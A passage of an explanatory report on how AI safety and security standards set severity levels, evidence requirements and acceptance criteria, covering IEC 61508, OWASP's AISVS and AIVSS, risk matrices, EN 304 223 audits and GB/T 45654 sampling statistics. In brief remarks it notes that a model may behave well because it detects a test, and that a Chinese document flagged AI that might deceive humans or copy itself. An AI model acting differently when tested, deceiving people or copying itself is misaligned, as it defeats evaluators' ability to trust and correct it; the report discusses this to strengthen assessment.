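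The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers Class I software on its own, but it covers Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. Voting on the draft closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). If the third edition is published before TS 22440, it will refer developers of Class II systems to requirements they can't yet use.

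For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262 and on ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that can't recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the vehicle-level hazard analysis from those standards and adds guidance on deriving safety requirements for AI components, choosing data and arguing that the result is safe. A lane-centring hazard at level D therefore stays at level D when a neural network does the steering, but the manufacturer shows that the network is good enough in a different way.

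### Why failure targets are hard to apply to learned models

A warehouse sensor fails when a part breaks, and engineers can estimate how often that happens. A learned model instead gives wrong answers on particular kinds of input, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur.

Suppose the ambulance model misses 1 in 1,000 urgent calls from people with a standard accent and 1 in 10 from people with a strong regional accent. If 1% of callers have a strong regional accent, the model misses about 0.2% of urgent calls, which is within the range for SIL 2. If the service expands into a region where 20% of callers do, the same model misses about 2.1% there, which only meets SIL 1. A certificate that gave only the first region's failure rate would understate the rate in the second by a factor of about ten.

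Attackers make failure rates even harder to estimate. A person who finds a phrase that makes a model fail can use it a thousand times in an afternoon, whereas a sensor doesn't fail more often because someone has studied it. Demonstrating a low failure rate also takes a very large number of test cases, even when the inputs are stable.

Software developers usually follow a demanding process and then claim to have met the target, but this approach doesn't transfer easily to AI either. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from a British professional body for engineers, explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on showing that a system's behaviour is deterministic and safe. With machine learning, much of the behaviour comes from the data. Reading a neural network's code shows how it multiplies numbers, but not whether it will recognise a stroke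 from a caller's description. IET finds no agreed norms for good safety practice in AI, so developers have no established process to follow as a substitute for measuring the failure rate.

Numerical targets are still useful where conditions are narrow and stable, as with a camera that checks whether a guard is closed on one type of machine. They can also apply to the whole system. If a simple mechanical limit prevents a robot from moving faster than walking pace, engineers can calculate the limit's reliability without knowing anything about the model that steers the robot.

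### The three levels of AISVS

OWASP's levels for its AISVS requirements don't use failure rates. Each organisation picks a target level for its system.

| Level | Kind of control | Systems it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems |
| 2 | Standard controls | Customer-facing systems, production systems and those that process personal data |
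| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries |

The number therefore indicates both the weight of a requirement and the tier of a system, so a company aiming for Level 2 can filter the list. OWASP suggests at least Level 2 for most production systems. The parcel chatbot would be Level 2 because customers use it, and the ambulance version would need Level 3.

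The descriptions suggest that a control moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it matters mainly for sensitive data or consequential decisions, and from Level 2 to Level 3 when it defends against skilled attackers. But OWASP's introduction gives no rule for borderline cases, so a drafter adding a requirement has to choose its level by comparing it with existing ones.

The system descriptions also overlap. An AI agent that only employees use is an internal tool, which suggests Level 1, but it needs far more than the basics if it can delete the company's customer database. "Regulated industries" can suggest too high a level, since a bank's chatbot for the staff canteen menu hardly needs Level 3. Companies would do better to choose a level by what the system can do and access than by who uses it.

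### Scoring a vulnerability with AIVSS

OWASP has a separate project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), that scores individual security flaws after someone has found them. AISVS levels, by contrast, exist before anyone examines a system. An AIVSS score is closest to harm severity, but it also depends on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw.

AIVSS starts from CVSS, the security industry's usual scale for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. AIVSS version 0.5, from 2025, adds a second score out of 10 for traits that make an AI agent riskier, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory. Each of the ten traits is worth 0, 0.5 or 1. The final score is the average of the two scores, reduced slightly if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

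The average can rank a flaw with a high CVSS score below one with a much lower score. A flaw that exposes every customer's conversations, with a CVSS score of 9, averages only 5.5 in a simple chatbot with 2 points for agent traits. A flaw with a CVSS score of 4 averages 6.5 in a highly autonomous agent with 9 points. This makes some sense, because an agent with many tools can turn a small flaw into a large incident. But the chatbot's lack of tools doesn't make the exposure of those conversations any less serious. A formula in which agent traits could only raise the CVSS score would avoid this problem. Until AIVSS adopts one, a company that uses it to decide what to fix first should look at both scores before the average.

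### How a risk matrix can rank hazards wrongly

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known criticism of risk matrices. It shows that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks and, in some circumstances, do worse than guessing.

A risk matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss. Suppose that probability and harm each run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two matrix splits both at 0.5. Hazards that are low on both are rated "low", those that are high on both are "high", and the rest are "medium". Suppose also that more harmful hazards are rarer, so that probability and harm always add up to 0.75. A hazard with harm of 0.1 and probability of 0.65 is "medium", with an expected harm of 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for both is "low", but its expected harm is 0.14. Every "low" hazard in this example has a higher expected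 harm than every "medium" one, so a coin toss would pick the worse of the two more often than the matrix does.

The pattern is realistic, since many systems have frequent small failures and rare large ones. It also affects the military matrix above. Consider two hazards:

- An accident that would cost $900,000 has a 1 in 2 million chance of happening. It is marginal and improbable, so the risk level is Medium. The expected loss is 45 cents.
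- An accident that would cost $90,000 has a 1 in 200 chance of happening. It is negligible and, on the example scale in the standard's appendix, occasional, so the risk level is Low. The expected loss is $450.

The matrix puts the first hazard higher, although its expected loss is a thousand times smaller.

Defenders of matrices can reasonably reply that expected loss isn't all that matters, since most people would pay more to prevent one accident with a hundred deaths than a hundred accidents with one death each. That justifies extra weight for catastrophes, but it doesn't help much with a choice between losing $900,000 and losing $90,000. A better defence is that engineers often have no reliable probabilities, and wouldn't need the matrix if they did. The Department of Defense itself generally prefers numerical data where they exist and lets programmes adapt the matrix with formal approval.

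The probabilities of AI hazards are usually guesses, so risk matrices are likely to remain in use. They work reasonably well for deciding who must review a hazard, but poorly for deciding which of two hazards to fix first. Users should record the estimates beside the result so that a reviewer can see how close a hazard was to the next cell.

Matrices also put no upper limit on their top category, so one death and ten thousand deaths are both "catastrophic". A standard for models that could help someone make a biological weapon needs at least one category above "catastrophic".

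### When developers classify their own systems

A lower level means fewer requirements, less testing and an earlier launch, so a developer who picks the level has a reason to pick a low one. This doesn't prove that developers cheat, but the lane-centring example shows how much one plausible assumption can change the level. NHTSA's analysts split cars that can steer and control their speed, but still need an attentive driver, into two groups. The lane-centring hazards ranged from level B to level D where the design kept the driver engaged, but were all level D where it let the driver's attention drift. A manufacturer that wants a lower level can cite a study, mentioned by NHTSA, which found that a distracted driver might respond to an alert in 0.7 seconds, even though other studies put the time before the driver's attention is back on the road at around 10 seconds.

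The AI Act allows similar choices. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't actually high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as the provider documents its reasons.

Taking the decision away from developers entirely would cause its own problems. They know the system best, and no regulator could classify every chatbot. Existing standards limit the temptation in several ways that AI standards could copy:

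- **Make ignorance expensive.** Under MIL-STD-882E, if a software developer skips the analysis for index 1, the project has to record the risk as High. Someone then has to pay for the analysis or formally accept a High risk.
- **Use the worst case.** ISO 26262 requires the strictest level that a hazard reaches in any driving scenario, so a manufacturer can't average a dangerous situation away.
- **Bring in people with something to lose.** The Department of Defense requires a representative of the users to agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.
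- **Ask for independence.** The third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on how independent the people who check a safety system have to be.
- **Tie the level to a fact.** The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That is hard to argue with, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model can do plenty of harm.

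For most AI standards, the best option is to let the developer propose a severity level with written reasons and let the assessor reject it. The assessor should be able to record a nonconformity for the classification itself. Otherwise, a developer could label an ambulance model "low-risk", and the model could pass every requirement for that level without anyone being entitled to question the label.

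### Stricter evidence for worse harm

A standard can require stronger evidence where failures would be worse, even if nobody can set a sound failure rate for the model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls this "evidence-proportionality". The more severe and irreversible the possible failure, the stricter the evidence requirements for a safety claim should be. Navaie cites aviation, where the design target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion flight hours, but doesn't propose that figure for AI. AI researchers lack the accident statistics and stable conditions that would make it meaningful.

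Irreversibility should be considered separately from severity, because the two don't always go together. A $10 million outage is severe, but a company can recover from it. Releasing a model's weights may have caused little harm so far, but once thousands of people have downloaded them, the company can't recall them if it finds a mistake in the pre-release safety tests.

In practice, a standard could keep one requirement for everyone and change what counts as proof. For the requirement that reviewers can correct the chatbot's ratings, the evidence might look like this:

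| Result of a wrong rating | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A late refund, which the company can put right | The developer's own test log |
| A lasting financial loss | The log, plus a sample of the tests repeated by an independent assessor |
| A death | Independent tests before launch on cases the developer hasn't seen, a safety case, and regular checks in service |

MIL-STD-882E already does something similar with its software index. The idea also fits the IET's advice to take a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

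Independent evidence, the strictest kind, hardly exists yet. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, so the true share could be as high as 28%. Even so, if a standard required independent evidence for every dangerous system tomorrow, there would probably be too few people able to supply it.

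More evidence isn't always better. A Nimrod aircraft crashed in 2006 despite having a full safety case. With AI, Navaie also takes seriously the possibility that a model behaves well because it has detected the test. A hundred tests that the model recognises may provide weaker evidence than one that it doesn't, so a higher severity level should require different kinds of evidence as well as more of it.

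Stricter evidence requirements also give developers a reason to seek a lower severity level. If a system that could cause a death must undergo a year of independent testing, the chatbot company has an incentive to argue that a human call handler would always catch the mistake. An assessor should ask for evidence of that before agreeing to a lower level.

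## Writing acceptance criteria for documents and processes

A company meets most of the requirements in EN 304 223 by doing things like keeping an inventory, training its staff, publishing a policy or testing a plan, so much of the evidence that assessors see is paperwork. The standard doesn't define when an inventory or a plan is good enough to pass, which makes these requirements harder to assess than they look.

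The simplest acceptance criterion for an incident plan is that the plan exists. Any assessor can check this in a minute, but a company could meet it with a template it never filled in. If the drafter requires an "adequate" plan instead, one assessor may accept a list of phone numbers while another expects a full rehearsal, so the company can't tell before the audit whether its plan will pass.

### Content, date, owner and proof of use

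A criterion between these two extremes needs four parts: what the document contains, how recent it is, who is responsible for it, and some proof that people use it. For three requirements in EN 304 223, they might look like this:

| | Inventory of assets (5.2.1-1) | Security training (5.1.1-1) | Incident plan (5.2.2-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Each model's version, supplier and connections to other systems | The attacks in the company's threat analysis that matter to each job | What sets the plan in motion, the first steps, and who can switch the system off |
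| Date | Updated within a week of any change | Reviewed in the past year | Reviewed in the past year and since the last change of model |
| Owner | A named person who approves changes | A named person who decides the content | A named person and a deputy |
| Proof of use | The assessor picks five models in service and finds all five in the inventory | Staff whom the assessor picks can explain how to report an attack | The record of a drill shows what went wrong and what the company changed |

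ETSI uses the first part when it recommends a minimum content for records of training data.

Proof of use matters most because it is the hardest to fake. Anyone can change the date on a document, and a language model can write a plausible incident plan in a minute. It is much harder to prepare an employee for questions when the company doesn't know whom the assessor will choose.

The time limits are the easiest part to criticize, because the choice of a week or a year is arbitrary. The UK government removed a six-month limit from its draft for being too prescriptive. A drafter who expects the same objection can leave the figure blank and require each company to fill it in, as NIST does.

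### NIST's "determine if" statements

NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) has the most fully developed method for assessing documents and processes. It gives an assessment procedure for each control in SP 800-53, NIST's main list of security controls. NIST wrote it for information systems in general, but most of it works just as well for a chatbot's incident plan.

Each procedure breaks a control into statements that begin "determine if", and the assessor finds each statement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". AT&T's *Apx M8 Incident Response High Impact* (2018) contains an older set for incident response tests. The assessor has to determine if the organisation:

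1. defines the tests;
2. defines how often it will run them;
3. runs those tests that often;
4. documents the results.

A company that holds a drill every year but never writes anything down would fail only the fourth statement, so it would know what to fix. The second and third statements also deal with the argument over time limits, because the company chooses the interval and the assessor holds it to that choice. The weakness is that a company can choose ten years, but a customer or regulator can prevent this by filling in the blank itself. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, does this for some controls, and its *Incident Response* shows where it has left the choice open.

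None of the four statements covers whether the test succeeded. A company could hold a drill every spring, fail to restore its system each time, document the failures and still pass. NIST's current list also includes control IR-3(3), under which organisations use test data to determine whether their incident response is effective and to improve it. Drafters who borrow the four statements should add this control.

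Breaking up a control doesn't remove vague wording either. UpGuard's *IR-8*, from a security vendor, counts 17 statements in IR-8, NIST's control on the incident response plan. The Aerospace Corporation's *IR-8* reproduces the control's text, which requires the plan to define which incidents people must report, include metrics, address how to share information about incidents and provide a "high-level approach" for how incident response fits into the organisation. An assessor can check that the plan defines reportable incidents, but could argue at length over whether an approach is high-level.

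Assessors can check a statement in three ways: examining documents and records, interviewing people, or testing a mechanism or activity. These methods can produce different results. The chatbot company's plan might give the night manager the power to switch the chatbot off, but the night manager may never have heard of the plan, and the switch may not work. An assessor who only examined the plan would miss both problems.

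NIST also has assessors choose how closely they look (depth) and how many things they look at (coverage), each of which can be basic, focused or comprehensive. For the chatbot that ranks complaints about late parcels, basic depth and coverage might mean a quick read of the plan and one drill record. For the ambulance version, a comprehensive assessment would include staff from several shifts, the full records of past incidents and a live test. In its companion guide for contractors that handle sensitive government information, NIST lets the customer define depth and coverage.

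This lets drafters require stricter evidence where the potential harm is worse, but an audit report must state the depth and coverage beside each verdict so that readers can tell whether "satisfied" followed a ten-minute skim or a week of tests.

### Applying the method to incident and recovery plans

Under Provision 5.2.2-5 of EN 304 223, developers and system operators "shall create, test and maintain" an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. The provision does not specify the minimum content of either plan or how often they must be tested.

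ETSI's guide, TR 104 128, suggests that a chatbot's plan might cover inputs designed to make the chatbot misbehave. If the external model supplier has an outage, the chatbot could switch to a backup supplier or a local model, or to pre-written messages if neither is available. For a fraud-detection model, the guide gives the example of starting an investigation when fraud signals jump by 20%. A numerical trigger is especially useful to an assessor, who can search the logs for a jump of that size and ask to see the investigation.

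With NIST's method and some of ETSI's content, the criteria for the operator of the parcel chatbot could be:

| Determine if | Method | Criterion for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has created both plans | Examine | Each plan names the chatbot, its current model and the plan's owner |
| The incident plan covers the likely incidents | Examine | For each attack in the threat analysis, the plan gives a trigger, a first step and a person who decides |
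| Staff can use the incident plan | Interview | Two people on shift, picked by the assessor, can find the plan and name who may switch the chatbot off |
| The operator has tested both plans | Examine | Drill records from the past year, and since the last change of model, give the date, the participants, the result and any faults |
| The recovery plan works | Test | While the assessor watches, the operator moves the chatbot to its fallback within the time given in the plan |
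| The operator maintains both plans | Examine | For each fault in the last drill, the operator has changed the plan or recorded why not |

The live test goes further than ETSI's text. Provision 5.2.2-5 requires the operator to test the recovery plan, but doesn't require the test to succeed. An assessor who failed an operator on that row would be enforcing a requirement that isn't in the standard. Acceptance criteria can interpret a requirement but can't add to it. For example, "create a plan" can reasonably mean a plan that covers the likely incidents. ETSI could add the live test in its next edition, and a customer could put it in a contract today.

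If the developer and operator are different companies, the developer needs separate criteria. The developer can restore an earlier version of the model, whereas an operator that uses the model through the developer's interface can only switch to something else. Neither set of criteria would determine how accurate the fallback has to be, which requires measuring a model's behaviour against statistical criteria.

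### ETSI's test cases for consumer devices

ETSI has written detailed criteria before, for internet-connected consumer devices, in TS 103 701 (ETSI, 2021). That document has a group of test cases for each provision of the consumer standard, EN 303 645. The groups have the same numbers as the provisions, so a reader who knows the requirement can find its test without a mapping table. Most groups include conceptual test cases, in which the laboratory compares the maker's description of its design with the provision, and functional test cases, in which it tests the device.

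TS 103 701 also distinguishes "check" from "assess", two verbs that most standards use loosely. "Check" means to make a simple comparison that needs no expertise, and "assess" means to analyse something with expert judgement. For instance, the laboratory checks whether the maker has given a justification for each recommendation it didn't follow. Any justification passes, so "not a priority" would be enough. If ETSI had written "assess", the laboratory could have rejected a weak justification, but two laboratories might have disagreed about which ones were weak.

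Some of the test cases would need little change for AI:

- On policies for reporting security flaws, the laboratory assesses whether anyone can read the maker's policy without, for example, a user account. EN 304 223 requires a "clear and accessible" policy of the same kind in Provision 5.2.2-4, so the same test would settle at least the second adjective.
- On passwords, the laboratory looks for ways of logging in that the maker left out of its documentation. An assessor of an AI inventory could likewise search the company's network and invoices for models that aren't on the list. Someone who starts from the inventory can only confirm what the company chose to include.

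Even these test cases depend on the laboratory's judgement. ETSI acknowledges that nobody can derive specific criteria for every kind of device from such general provisions, so the laboratory has to use its experience to adapt them. Future of Privacy Forum quotes the German cyber security agency, BSI, as saying that TS 103 701 "ensures that test results are comparable", but BSI also wrote a set of amendments, TR-03173, because the standard and its test cases were too generic to use without more detail.

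The equivalent for EN 304 223 is to be TS 104 216, a specification for conformance assessment. In the December 2025 standard, ETSI says the specification "provides guidance", as though it were already available. But Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that it was still in development, and there is no sign of a published text as of December 2026. ETSI seems to have started late. *AI Security Standards* (Cadzow, 2025), a presentation by the chair of ETSI's committee on AI security, lists the committee's active projects in May 2025, a month after the provisions first came out, and TS 104 216 isn't among them.

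For now, assessors have 72 provisions and a guide with many examples, but no official test for any provision. A certification body that wants to assess Provision 5.2.2-5 has to write its own criteria, and another body's criteria may be easier to meet. A buyer comparing two certificates should therefore ask both bodies for their criteria.

### Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP guidance

Assessors can also borrow from the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines and OWASP's wiki. The alliance has a version for companies that provide AI applications, so an auditor of the chatbot company doesn't have to work out which steps apply to a business that trains no models. One step under A&A-05 checks whether an audit's scope includes AI. This is a better criterion than "audits are adequate" because it has a yes-or-no answer, although a company could pass with one line about AI in a scope statement.

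OWASP's wiki covers attacks as well as audit steps, which helps when the steps don't fit the case. For example, C9.4.3 covers credential rotation. An auditor who knows that rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential will see that a ten-year schedule is useless, and can at least say so in the report. But people can edit the wiki after OWASP has locked the standard, so auditors should keep a dated copy of the page they used.

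Both sets of notes are only guidance, as is much of the other material that assessors rely on.

| Text | What it offers an assessor | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | The requirement to create, test and maintain plans | Anyone who claims to conform |
| TR 104 128 | Examples of what a plan might contain | Nobody |
| TS 104 216 | Methods for assessing the provisions, once ETSI publishes it | Nobody, unless a contract or certification scheme requires it |
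| TS 103 701 | Test cases for consumer devices | Laboratories in schemes that adopt it |
| SP 800-53A | "Determine if" statements and methods | Assessors of US federal systems, who can adapt the procedures |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Audit steps for each control | Nobody, unless a contract or certification scheme requires them |
| AISVS wiki | Audit steps, evidence and attacks | Nobody, unless a contract or certification scheme requires them |

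Certification schemes can make advisory text binding. ETSI expects that schemes for consumer devices may do this with the explanatory annexes of TS 103 701. A company should find out before the audit which texts its assessor will treat as binding, because it would be unfair to fail it for ignoring advice it hadn't been told was compulsory.

### Preventing paperwork that satisfies only the text

Detailed criteria make it more likely that two assessors will agree, but they also show a company exactly what to write. UpGuard describes a stale or incomplete plan as one of the easiest findings for an assessor to document. This can distort the audit, because an assessor with two days to check 17 statements may spend most of the time on approval dates and distribution lists and never find out whether the company can restore its chatbot.

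NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the draft of the current SP 800-53A, says that the purpose of assessments is to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, work as intended and produce the desired outcome, not to complete checklists or generate paperwork. A well-written plan is some evidence that controls are implemented correctly, but hardly any evidence that they work as intended or produce the desired outcome.

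The best remedy is to give every important requirement at least one criterion that a company can't meet by writing something. For an incident plan, the assessor could run a drill and choose the scenario on the day, such as a model supplier outage on a Sunday evening while the plan's owner is on a flight. This takes more time than reading a plan and may disrupt the business, so a standard might reserve full drills for systems that could seriously hurt someone. For other systems, the assessor could interview two employees for ten minutes, which even a small company can accommodate.

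Acceptance criteria need a rule against copied text, because a plan that would suit any company equally well probably won't help a particular one much in an emergency. NIST's control on incident response policy, as republished by Open Security Architecture, rules out policies and procedures that simply restate the control. Assessors can apply this quickly by looking for details that are true only of the company they are assessing, such as the name of its model supplier or the location of the off switch.

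A plan can also be good when the company writes it but wrong three months later because the model has changed. TS 104 008 (ETSI, 2026) addresses this with a method for automated, ongoing assessment of AI systems that keep changing. Software could check every night whether the model named in the plan is the one in service and warn the owner if it isn't, but it is much less able to judge whether the plan makes sense. A company that relied on software alone would check more often but would again prove only that a plan exists.

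Looser criteria have the opposite problem, but drafters sometimes can't avoid them. "A suitable fallback" may be the most that a general standard can require, because a pre-written message that is fine for a late parcel is dangerous for an ambulance call. The drafter can then publish worked examples of fallbacks that pass and fail, including a borderline one, and require assessors to write down their reasons. ETSI already requires laboratories using TS 103 701 to document the findings behind such verdicts so that others can reproduce the result.

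The committee should also test the criteria before publishing them by having two assessors judge the same documents independently. If one passes the parcel chatbot's recovery plan and the other fails it, the committee can ask each assessor which words led to the verdict and rewrite those words.

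## Writing acceptance criteria for model behaviour

Model behaviour is harder to assess consistently than a document such as a recovery plan. Two assessors who test the same chatbot may see different behaviour, because they ask different questions and because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A single answer, good or bad, proves little, so assessors have to judge from a sample. The acceptance criterion must therefore specify how to draw the sample and how good the result must be.

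### The parts of a statistical criterion

A criterion for behaviour needs seven parts. For the parcel chatbot, a criterion on missed urgent messages might look like this:

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which inputs the result applies to | Urgent messages that customers sent in the past three months |
| Sampling method | How the assessor picks from them | A random draw by the assessor |
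| Sample size | How many the assessor picks | 1,000 messages |
| Definition of failure | What counts as a bad outcome | The chatbot rates an urgent message as routine |
| Threshold | How often failure may happen | Less than 1% of the time |
| Confidence level | How sure the assessor has to be | 95% |
| Grader | Who or what makes the judgement | Two employees who decide which messages are urgent without seeing the chatbot's rating |

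The threshold applies to the chatbot's true failure rate, which nobody can observe directly. The threshold and the confidence level together determine the pass mark for the sample, here no more than four misses in 1,000. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only about 3% of the time. The same chatbot would pass more than half the time if the pass mark were simply 1% of the sample, or ten misses.

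If the drafter leaves out part of an acceptance criterion, the company gets to choose it. For example, if the criterion doesn't state the population of messages to test, the company could test only messages that contain the word "urgent".

### The numbers in GB/T 45654-2025

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (in English, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025) gives figures for most of these parts. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public.

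The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and public-order content, including subversion and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including rights to health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services where mistakes matter more, such as medicine and finance. Content with any of the first 29 risks counts as "illegal and unhealthy information".

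Some of the standard's numbers are in the binding text and others are in Appendix B, which is for reference.

| Subject | Binding text | Appendix B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | The provider shall not collect from a source, or train on its data, if a random sample has more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Check at least 10% of the provider's records of these samples |
| All training data | The provider shall filter all of it to remove such content | Check at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, with at least 96% clean, and at least 10% of the data by software, with at least 98% clean |
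| Model outputs | At least 90% of sampled outputs shall be free of all 31 risks | Build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, then test at least 1,000 by hand and at least 1,000 by software, with at least 90% clean each time |
| Questions to refuse | The model shall refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or unhealthy content | Build a bank of at least 500 and test at least 300, with at least 95% refused |
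| Questions to answer | The model shall answer all others | Build a bank of at least 500 and test at least 300, with at most 5% refused |
| Updates | The provider shall have a mechanism for assessing the service again after important updates | Check for a record of each new assessment |

The appendix also requires the main question bank to contain at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk. The provider should refresh all three banks at least monthly. A service does not conform to a requirement if it misses any of the expected results for it, apart from a few optional ones.

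The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels both appendices 资料性 (informative) and gives the sizes of the question banks without 应 ("shall"). The English translation adds "shall" in several places, including the 2,000-question minimum, which makes the appendix easy to mistake for binding text. Since no sample size is binding, a provider could ask ten questions, get nine clean answers and claim to have met the 90% requirement.

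The appendix is also more lenient than the binding text in places. The binding text requires a model to refuse every obviously extreme question and answer every other one, but a model that answers 15 of 300 extreme questions still passes under the appendix. Some tolerance is sensible, because no language model gets every refusal right. But informative text can't relax a "shall", so the drafters should have put the 95% threshold in the requirement.

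The 5% limit on data sources has a different gap, because neither the binding text nor the appendix specifies how many items a provider must sample from each source. Suppose 10% of a website's pages are illegal or unhealthy. A provider that samples 20 pages has about a 39% chance of finding at most one bad page and accepting the site. If it samples 1,000, it will almost never accept the site.

An earlier document, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, gave some of these numbers more force. It recommended the same question-bank sizes in its main text, using "should". It also called for providers to take measures such as suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the 2025 standard lets each provider choose the number. TC260-003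 included an instruction for providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to create biological weapons, but it set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits them.

### How Chinese regulators use the standard

The standard is formally voluntary, but it supports a mandatory filing with the internet regulator for providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, says that providers run the tests themselves or hire an agency of their choice, though industry insiders said that hardly anyone hired one. Providers submit their question banks, keyword lists and data-labelling rules with the application.

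NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial regulators often want better results than the standard requires. It recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%.

Regulators also run their own tests. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024, providers give officials test accounts before launch and may have to retrain the model several times until the officials are satisfied. Nobody outside knows exactly what the officials test. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, relaying Financial Times reporting, describes questions on politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping.

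The published 90% is therefore a minimum, and the pass mark that decides whether a service can launch is secret. Keeping the mark secret makes it harder to game, but a provider that fails can't cite a criterion to dispute the verdict.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and another 955 applications that call a filed model had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which gives no test scores. Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports that the public security ministry's cyber bureau regards filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety. The bureau adds that a company building on a filed model still has to do its own registration and safety assessment.

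### What 900 clean answers out of 1,000 show

GB/T 45654 defines its 90% as a share of the sample, so 900 clean answers out of 1,000 are enough to pass. A user cares more about the true rate, which is the share of clean answers the service would give over a very large number of similar questions.

If the true rate is exactly 90%, the number of clean answers in a sample of 1,000 will vary around 900 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The service will therefore reach 900 slightly more than half the time. A service with a true rate a little below 90% also has a fair chance of passing.

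To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, the assessor needs a score that a service with a true rate of exactly 90% would reach no more than 5% of the time. The exact calculation gives 916, and a common approximation gives 917. The table compares the two pass marks.

| True rate of clean answers | Chance of scoring 900 or more | Chance of scoring 916 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Almost none |
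| 89% | 17% | Less than 1% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 93% | Almost certain | 96% |

A pass mark of 900 gives the benefit of the doubt to the provider, while 916 gives it to the public. But with a pass mark of 916, a service with a true rate of 92%, which is good enough, fails three times in ten. A bigger sample helps both the provider and the public. With 5,000 questions, the pass mark falls to 90.7%, and a service with a true rate of 91% passes about 76% of the time instead of 27%.

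*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example with the same threshold. A score of 94 out of 100 isn't enough evidence that a model's true accuracy is above 90%, because a model with 90% accuracy would score at least that well about 12% of the time. A score of 188 out of 200 is also 94%, but the larger sample makes it sufficient evidence.

The same reasoning applies to the refusal test. To show that a model refuses more than 95% of extreme questions, a provider needs 292 refusals out of 300, or 97.3%. NetEase's advice to aim for 97% is very close to this, though it may not be based on statistics.

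These calculations assume that the provider takes the test once. A service with a true rate of 89% has a 17% chance of reaching 900. If the provider can take the test four times with fresh questions and report the best result, the chance rises to about 53%. A criterion should therefore require the provider to report every attempt.

A service can also score well overall while failing completely on some of the risks. In a provider's bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 20 makes up 1%. A service could give a bad answer to every question on ten such risks, including leaks of private information and harm to health, and still score about 90%. A separate threshold for each serious risk would prevent this but require far more than 20 questions per risk.

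### When failures are rare

A 10% failure rate might be tolerable for minor faults but would be unacceptable for an ambulance service. If the threshold is very low, the assessor will often see no failures and has to work out what that proves.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the assessor runs *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate the assessor can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

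| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An assessor needs about 30,000 trials with no failures to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If one trial fails, the assessor needs about 47,000 trials in total. Grading 30,000 answers at one minute each would take a person 500 hours.

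A criterion should set the number of different situations as well as the number of trials, because trials that use versions of the same question are not independent. If the model being tested fails on one version, it will often fail on the others too. Suppose an assessor saves money by having a language model turn 300 questions into 100 versions each, and the results for versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. Each question's 100 versions then give about as much information as two independent questions, so the 30,000 trials give only about as much as 600 independent ones.

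Testing the model's answers alone is seldom enough for very rare failures. The ambulance service could reduce the number of trials it needs by adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a rule that sends any call mentioning chest pain to a person. The safeguard needs its own test and helps only with the calls it catches.

### Mistakes by the grader

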